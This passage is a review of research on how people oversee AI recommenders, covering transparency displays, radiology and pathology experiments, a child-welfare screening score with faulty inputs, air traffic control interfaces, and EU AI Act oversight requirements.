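Seventeen participants wanted to know exactly what the system's figures covered, such as whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve. Only four asked how the system weighted the criteria, and three asked why it had recommended an airport. This supports Srivastava and Feigh's view that operators often need the recommender's inputs more than an account of its algorithm. It also shows that displaying an input is not enough if the operator can't tell what the number means.

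When the system did not recommend the airport they favoured, some pilots edited its criteria, relaxing those they thought unimportant until it did, and took the result as confirmation. This is weak confirmation, since they had changed the criteria to get it. In one case, relaxing the criteria did not produce the recommendation the pilot wanted and he reconsidered his choice, which is a better use of the feature.

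### Transparency displays for uncrewed vehicles

Research on drones and other uncrewed vehicles has its own standard for what a system should show. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT. It adapts the three levels of situation awareness, which are perceiving, understanding and projecting, to what an operator should know about an automated agent:

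| Level | What the display shows | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal, status and plan | Send drone 2 by the northern route |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the constraints it considered | Strong winds in the south would slow the drone down |
| 3 | Its projections and their uncertainty | Arrival in six minutes, but fog could delay it |

Designers usually add the levels cumulatively, so a level 3 display also contains the first two.

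Mercado et al. (2016) tested the model with people who acted as operators directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each level of transparency. In three of the eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

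Performance improved as the display showed more information, and neither workload nor response time increased. Trust also rose, although the agent was wrong just as often at every level of information. This is less worrying than if trust had risen without performance, but the extra trust is not evidence of calibration.

The agent's errors resemble those of the landing planner when a passenger was ill, since both systems lacked a fact that the operator had. Greater transparency seems to have helped in the vehicle task and may have hurt in the cockpit task. This may be because displaying the agent's reasoning can reveal an omission. If the listed reasons are speed, fuel and sensor range, an operator who has just read the commander's orders may notice that the orders are missing. The pilots saw reasons that concerned only the safety of the route and landing, which could all be correct and still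 distract them from the patient.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's systematic review of this research, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), found 17 controlled experiments. Overall, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

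These experiments provide little evidence about whether context or explanations improved performance, because SAT displays combine the two. "Strong winds in the south" is the agent's reason for going north, but it also describes the weather, which an operator could use to plan a route without considering the agent's reasoning. The level 3 forecast of fog is likewise information about the environment. When performance improves between levels 1 and 2, operators may have understood the agent better, or they may just have learned about the wind.

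Researchers could separate the effects of task context and explanation by showing the winds to all operators and telling only half of them how much weight the agent gave the winds. Any difference between the halves would then come from the explanation. The landing-planner experiment came closer to this design than the SAT experiments did, because its pilots had the facts in every condition. In that experiment, the reasons increased trust more clearly than they improved decisions.

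### Patient history and AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on context, with 227 professional radiologists, about 60% of whom had already used AI tools at work. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients, estimated the probability of each condition, and recommended whether to treat or follow up.

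The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and whether they saw an AI's probabilities for each condition. Some radiologists assessed different patients under each of the four combinations. Others assessed the same patients again after at least two weeks, so that the researchers could see how one person's judgment of the same case changed.

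Patient history improved diagnosis on average, while AI predictions did not. The AI was a 2019 academic model trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards its predictions. This improved their performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. The predictions also helped when the radiologists were unsure of their own judgment and did harm when they were confident.

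A patient's history helps physicians interpret an X-ray. An opaque patch may be fluid, pus or blood. An infection such as pneumonia is more likely if the patient has had a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if the patient has had no cough. The AI had only the X-ray, which doesn't include this information.

So the patient's history was not shared task context, and the radiologists improved because they had extra facts, not because they checked the advice better. The experiment compared context with advice and did not include explanations, so it can't show that radiologists would gain more from a patient's history than from an explanation of the AI's advice.

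The standard for a correct diagnosis may also have somewhat favoured participants who saw the patient's history. No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues averaged the opinions of five specialist chest radiologists, who had seen both the history and the X-ray. Participants who saw the history therefore had the same information as these specialists. However, the researchers got similar results with several other standards, and it would be odd to define the right diagnosis without information that any hospital would use.

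### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Why did accurate predictions not help? The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same evidence. Their model describes a radiologist's final judgment as

log final odds = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(the radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own opinion (*d*), and takes into account what they have already seen when judging the strength of the AI's evidence. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion (*b* < *d*), which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both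 came partly from the same X-ray.

A hypothetical example shows how these mistakes interact. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. Taken alone, the AI's prediction is four times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent. But the prediction is based mostly on the same shadow, so for someone who has already seen the shadow, it is only 1.2 times as likely when the disease is present.

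| How the radiologist uses the prediction | Odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Allows for the overlap | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Treats it as independent, with half weight (*b* = ½) | 6 to 1 | 86% |

The radiologist in the last row counts the shadow twice, and so ends up too confident even though they give the AI too little weight by one standard. Advice to trust the AI more would move their estimate towards 92% and make it worse. The same advice would help if the AI had found something that the radiologist missed.

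Explanations might therefore have a use that the experiment did not test. If the AI marked the area behind its prediction, a radiologist could see whether it was the shadow they had already noticed or a different one. This would help them judge whether the AI's opinion was new evidence, even if it did not persuade them that the AI was right. Training did not solve the problem in this experiment, even though participants had read about the AI's accuracy and seen 50 example patients with its predictions.

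Because of these errors, the researchers calculate that a hospital would do best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would benefit from the combination. A current model would probably be more accurate than the 2019 model, which would strengthen the case for using the AI alone, but it would not stop people from counting the same evidence twice.

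### Marks on a scan

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues did test marks of this kind in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024). In their 2023 experiment, 125 participants from ten countries looked for bleeding in 50 head scans, each accompanied by patient information. They reviewed every scan three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and an annotated image. Because participants always had the patient information, the experiment measured the effect of adding an explanation to context.

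In the trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, the annotations reduced underreliance and improved both performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were other physicians or trainees, and that the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI, which would take someone who is otherwise right 80% of the time to about 88%.

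This figure combines the benefits of the advice and the annotations, and it covers only cases in which the advice was correct. It therefore shows that correct, annotated advice helps, but not how much the annotations contributed or what effect they had when the AI was wrong. The benefit was in accuracy rather than speed, since reading time fell by about two seconds at most, which was not significant.

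The researchers' main conclusion is that rejecting right advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. This may be partly because right advice was four times as common. Suppose a doctor rejects 15% of right recommendations and accepts 40% of wrong ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, underreliance lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points and overreliance by only 8, even though the doctor is much worse at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice. The conclusion is useful for a hospital with a similar AI, but would not apply to a hospital whose AI makes many more errors.

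Other medical experiments are less favourable to explanations. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners assessed chest X-rays with an AI that gave written explanations, heatmaps or both. Written explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding heatmaps reduced it. This would fit the idea that explanations help when people can check them. A reader may accept a plausible sentence about an enlarged heart, but a heatmap over the wrong part of the chest gives them a reason to doubt it.

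Heatmaps alone may not be enough to show clinicians that an AI is flawed. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased predictions cut the clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations it was 63.9%, which was not a significant difference. An explanation should reveal this kind of flaw, as LIME did for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. But the clinicians were busy diagnosing a patient, not evaluating a classifier, and they had to work out from a coloured image that the AI was relying on the wrong information.

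Cabitza (2023) reports two further studies, one with 12 radiologists reading knee scans and one with 44 people of varying expertise reading heart traces. AI support was useful in both, but explanations could have no effect or do harm, which the paper calls the "white-box paradox".

Averages may hide large differences between individuals. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. An AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but the effect of adding explanations varied between clinicians. The paper also cites earlier work that found no correlation between how useful clinicians rated an explanation and how much it influenced their decisions. The fact that all 12 pilots preferred a display with reasons is therefore poor evidence that the reasons improved their choices.

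### Specialists and less experienced users

Non-specialists seem to gain more from annotations. In the brain-scan trial, novices in particular rated annotated advice as more useful than plain advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* that physicians who were not radiologists benefited considerably from annotated advice, and more than radiologists did. An emergency physician may need help to see an abnormality that a radiologist often sees unaided.

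All the advice in the X-ray experiment was correct, so the physicians could only gain by following it. The result doesn't show that non-specialists can use annotations to reject bad advice, and there is reason to think they are worse at it. A study of skin lesions published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 included both physicians and laypeople. According to Digital Health Insights, participants saw an AI's prediction alone, with a written explanation or with images of similar cases. Physicians used explanations to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt the explanation as their own view, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's biomedical informatics department.

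Expertise only partly protected the physicians. They deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming a judgment, and written explanations shown first had an especially strong effect. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* also reports that the AI did better than people on subtle signs of disease, while people did better on images with unusual features or irrelevant objects. Doctors can use this difference because they can see unusual features in the image, but they have to know that such features are a warning that the AI may be wrong. Neither the image nor a fluent explanation of the diagnosis would reveal this.

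Specialists can also be too reluctant to follow an AI. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), radiologists diagnosing prostate cancer did better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself, because they overruled it too often. The researchers then told the radiologists how accurate they had been alone and with the AI, and how accurate the AI had been by itself. This feedback did not significantly improve their results, much as a statement of overall accuracy had done little for the people who judged incomes.

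The medical results conflict most directly on when to show the AI's answer. Cabitza found that showing it first worked better than asking for a human judgment first, while the skin-lesion study suggests getting the human judgment first as a safeguard. Both can be right, because seeing the answer first makes people follow it more, as it did in the prostate study. This helps when the AI is better than its users and they tend to overrule it. It does harm when the AI is weaker or fails on cases its users could have handled. A hospital would need to know how its own doctors compare with the AI, and on which cases, before choosing the order.

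## Observation of recommenders in use

In the experiments, researchers chose what appeared on the operator's screen. At work, operators can also open other files, phone someone or ask a colleague, and they answer to a manager for the result. Field studies show which of these sources people turn to when they doubt a recommender, but they provide much less evidence about whether the doubts were justified.

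### A fault in a child-welfare score

Workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, calculated from public records that include the family's criminal history and earlier reports. The score reflects the risk that someone will report the child again or that the county will remove the child from home. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool flags the call for mandatory investigation, and closing the call requires a supervisor's approval.

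*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers a period when faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw wrong scores. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers did.

The fault created a natural experiment because it changed the score but not the call or the underlying records, which workers could still open. The researchers could therefore compare calls that had the same score on screen but deserved different ones. Testing whether workers catch errors would normally require showing them false scores on purpose, which would be unethical when a child may be in danger.

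| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| Flagged as mandatory, all calls | 66% |
| Flagged as mandatory because of an error | 57% |

Workers investigated underestimated calls about twice as often as other calls in the same range of scores. They were worse at catching overestimates. The investigation rates for overestimated calls and other calls differed clearly only among the highest scores, and even there workers investigated most of the overestimated calls.

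The investigators' findings support the workers' choices. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low and to 15% of the others. The investigating caseworkers don't see the score, as Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) note in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, so it can't have influenced them directly. But nobody knows what they would have found if they had investigated the calls that the hotline closed.

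The fault was not random, though, because it replaced entries with zeros and so could affect only families who had something on record. Anyone who read those records would have been more worried about these families, whether or not the score looked odd. As in the Mars experiments, people disagreed more with wrong advice, but that doesn't prove they knew when it was wrong. "Wrong" here means only that the score differed from the recalculated one, and some differences arose because the county later changed its view of who had harmed the child, which the workers could not have known at the time.

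After the tool arrived, workers investigated 71% of the calls that deserved a mandatory flag, up from 58%. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool, but they also found that workers investigated such calls at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. This is puzzling, because a low score can hardly have prompted more investigations. The tool may have made workers read the records more carefully, or large errors may have been too rare for a precise estimate.

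The workers had plenty of task context but no explanation, since the tool displayed neither its reasons nor its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to records was a key reason the workers succeeded. They are unsure how an explanation would have affected the workers. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. The records also helped because they were a separate, correct copy. If the false zeros had been in the county's database, workers would have seen them there too.

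### What call workers knew and wanted to know

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the same agency. They saw the screeners use the tool for seven recommendations and two supervisors use it for 14 decisions, so much of the study's evidence comes from the interviews.

Workers said they overrode the tool mainly because of what the caller alleged and the family's circumstances. Several had seen high scores that resulted from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other. In one case, the score seemed high because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but workers investigated because of a visiting relative whom the tool had no data on. Only the workers had this information, so these overrides are weak evidence of how well people check a recommender's use of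 information available to both.

An override does not necessarily mean that the tool's prediction was wrong. The tool estimates the risk of removal over two years, while workers mostly ask whether a child is safe now. A worker can accept that the long-term risk is high and still close a call about a teenager missing school. Counting overreliance and underreliance assumes that the tool predicts the same thing workers are assessing.

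Workers had the records but still wanted explanations. Eight of the 13 asked which factors the tool used and how it weighted them. The agency had deliberately told them little because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. So they guessed scores before running the tool, compared notes, and sometimes recalculated a score with one relative left out, which is a manual version of what LIME does when it switches features off.

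Workers' conclusions about the score were often right, but they were partly wrong to believe that a report with more people on it got a higher score. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators raise the score, but additional children lower it. A list of weights would have corrected the mistake, though the study can't show that it would have improved decisions.

Workers also sometimes agree with the tool without judging it to be right. Managers reviewed overrides every month, and some workers followed high scores against their own judgment to avoid overriding too often. Overriding a mandatory flag also required a written justification, which they found tedious. Better information on the screen would not address either problem.

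Interviews alone would have missed some of this influence. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but during an observation they switched from closing a call to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score that was still below the mandatory level.

Workers can also use their knowledge of a family to correct for records that count too heavily in the tool's scores. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), on a companion study of the same tool, quotes a worker who considered a ten-year-old prison term irrelevant. The paper credits workers with reducing the racial disparities that the scores would have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues had compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced and found no significant change in disparities. Both findings can be true, because workers may have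 offset disparities in the scores, leaving the disparities in decisions roughly the same as before the tool.

### Radiologists and unexplained results

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a ten-month observational study of 40 radiologists in three departments of a US teaching hospital. It covers more than 1,000 diagnoses, some made without AI. Radiologists formed their own view before opening the AI's result, which came without an explanation. In each department, the result conflicted with their view in most of the observed cases.

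| Diagnosis | What radiologists could check it against | Usual response to a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | CT scans in thin slices, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Examined the marked area and often revised their view |
| Breast cancer | Mammograms from several angles, earlier images, health records | Glanced at the marked area and dismissed it |
| Bone age in children | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images | Looked at the same images again and rarely changed their view |

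In one lung case, the AI marked three spots that the radiologist had not flagged. He was not told why, but he inspected each spot, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. This is good evidence that skilled operators can sometimes check an opaque recommendation without an explanation, in line with Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability.

Breast radiologists also had a lot of context, so the amount of context can't fully explain the difference. They had more than 100 patients a day, with less than three minutes for each, and their question was harder. A lung radiologist can often tell a nodule from a blood vessel by following it through neighbouring slices, whereas a mammogram may not show whether a suspicious area is malignant. Context seems to help most when the operator can use it to answer the question the recommendation raises, and has time to do so.

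The bone-age radiologists had the clearest use for an explanation. The AI gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, while they worked in whole years, and they wondered whether it relied on the wrist or the fingers. They considered some bones more reliable than others, so knowing which ones it used could have helped them decide whether to discount the result. The algorithm's developers could produce maps of the areas that influenced it, but the hospital had not installed them.

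Lebovitz and colleagues prefer the lung radiologists' approach, which they call "engaged augmentation". They can't show that it produced better diagnoses, because the hospital rarely learned what happened to patients. In one breast case, a radiologist ordered more images of an area that the AI had left unmarked, and a colleague then judged it benign. The AI may have been right, but confirming that would take years of follow-up. The departments also differed in disease, images and workload, and nobody assigned radiologists to them at random.

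### What clinicians ask to see

For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted much more than the reasons behind a particular prediction. Before using the AI, they wanted to know its strengths and weaknesses, what its designers had optimised it for, and whose medical standards it reflected. They compared this to knowing a colleague's habits, such as a tendency to grade cancers severely.

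This is closest to a description of the error boundary, rather than task context or a local explanation. In a later study, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) tried to supply such a description to 20 pathologists. Ordinary accuracy figures didn't help much, because the pathologists did not know how accurate they themselves were on the same kinds of case. Spitzer and colleagues suggest the same about delegation.

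The developers therefore used their measurements to write advice for pathologists. They had found that the AI was particularly good at separating the two lowest grades of cancer, which pathologists sometimes confused. In the training slides, they advised pathologists to consider the AI's suggestion carefully if they were unsure between these grades and the AI proposed the lower one. Participants called this advice the most useful part of the slides. They also graded more accurately with the AI than without it, but everyone had received the slides, so the study doesn't show how much the slides contributed.

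The request also led the developers to change the AI. Pathologists asked how it handled difficult material such as crushed tissue, and the developers couldn't say because nobody had labelled those cases. They later added the labels, mainly to improve the model, and could then answer the question. A company that can't tell operators where its recommender fails may not have measured it.

Qian Yang and colleagues started from the observation that clinicians often check one another's suggestions by citing research. In *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), they used GPT-3 to find and summarise relevant studies and showed these beside the AI's advice, instead of explaining how the model worked. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had built an earlier version, the *Clinical Evidence Engine*. According to *When do doctors trust the AI's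 recommendation*, the screen also listed the patient's history and test results, so it combined literature with task context.

The idea suits a black box because a clinical trial can support a treatment however the AI arrived at it. But the trial doesn't show that the AI interpreted the patient's case correctly. The prototype searched for research that supported the AI's suggestion, so it gave doctors little reason to reject a bad one. In an interview with Healio (*AI offers medical advice to clinicians like a colleague*, 2023), Yang said that clinicians in neurology, psychiatry and palliative care appreciated the evidence, but that doesn't show that they accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

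Operators sometimes object to information that researchers expect to help. *Sibyl* (2021) developed a set of displays for child-welfare screeners and tried including the full histories of similar past cases. Screeners feared that the histories would bias decisions or create self-fulfilling prophecies, and they were dropped from the decision screen. County officials thought the histories might still help with reviewing odd predictions afterwards. The objection is serious in child welfare, where a child's past removal from home may reflect an earlier worker's bias. It applies less to a record of how often the AI was right about similar cases, although someone still has to decide what counts as right.

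### Recent studies in medicine

The newest tools offer more than the scores and marks that the hotline workers and radiologists received. Some write out a treatment plan, and others let clinicians explore the factors behind a prediction. It is less clear that working habits have changed, because most recent evidence comes from user studies and prepared cases rather than long observation of ordinary work.

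*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) studied 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. They came to trust the AI by checking whether the factors it weighted most made medical sense. Their confidence rose significantly with the AI's help, but their diagnostic accuracy did not, though a modest gain could have gone undetected with so few participants. A hospital that measured only its doctors' confidence would still have judged the tool a success. Vanderbilt University's summary (*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine*, 2026) of a review of 45 studies similarly reports that explanations can raise clinicians' trust but may also lead them to accept wrong advice.

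In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians used some of the AI's suggestions and left others. Reviewing the suggestions raised their adherence to clinical guidelines to 70%, with few harmful changes. They used the AI most for hospital and specialist cases outside their normal work. That is sensible if the advice is good, but they would also find mistakes hardest to spot in those cases.

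*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found no significant change in the quality of clinicians' decisions with any form of AI support. The researchers did find signs of what they call "advice adaptation", in which advice influences a decision without the clinician simply accepting or rejecting it. For example, a doctor might see a recommendation for a higher drug dose, reconsider the patient's blood pressure and choose a third option. This kind of influence would not show up in a count of accepted and rejected recommendations.

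Radiologists are also debating who should supply the context. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* assigns clinical context and judgment to the radiologist. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes a proposal for AI to gather the patient's background from health records before the radiologist interprets the scan. This would save time and give radiologists the history that improved diagnosis in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but the AI would also choose which parts of that history they see.

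### What to show an air traffic controller, and when

An air traffic controller may have only seconds to read anything. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the control tower at Alicante, a single-runway airport in Spain. A model predicts when each arriving aircraft will land. An optimisation program then orders the arrivals and departures so that the last aircraft finishes with the runway as early as possible.

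Construal level theory, from psychology, holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones in detail. The designers took the idea of layers of information, each with a target reading time, from this theory. They adapted a six-layer model from military systems, in which the deepest layer takes over an hour to read, and cut it to four layers after consulting controllers.

| Level | What the controller sees | When | Target reading time |
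|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Before and during work | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new sequence and a brief reason | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | During work, on request | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes | After the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

The first level is task context, the second is a recommendation with a short explanation, and the third combines the two. Controllers can therefore have both kinds of support without reading both at once. In heavy traffic they might stop at the second level and look at the third when traffic is lighter.

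The short explanations contain less information than the plan suggests. For each aircraft, the screen shows the expected time on the runway, and after a swap it also shows which aircraft is now first. The swap may have happened because an arriving aircraft changed speed or a departing one started its engines, but the published wording for level 2 includes neither cause. A controller who wants to know whether the change makes sense has to open level 3, which is hardest to do in heavy traffic.

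The reading times are design targets, and controllers had tried only simple prototypes when the paper was written. Venditti and colleagues planned to test a realistic version at the end of 2025. To show that the layers support good decisions, that test would have to include some bad sequences and record whether controllers reject them in the time available.

### What EU law requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act set out what the people overseeing "high-risk" AI systems must be able to understand. The articles were due to apply from August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

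Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for each system must cover its accuracy, limitations and known risks, and any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to overreliance, and override it.

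Neither article requires a reason for every recommendation or a display of the situation, and on a plain reading, neither a reason nor a display would be enough alone. Records like those in Allegheny County can help a worker notice that a score looks wrong, and an explanation of one score may help someone interpret it, but neither describes the tool's limitations. The pathologists' training slides come closest to covering what overseers should understand under Article 14. A provider would probably need something like them, plus whatever context or explanation lets an operator check the case at hand.
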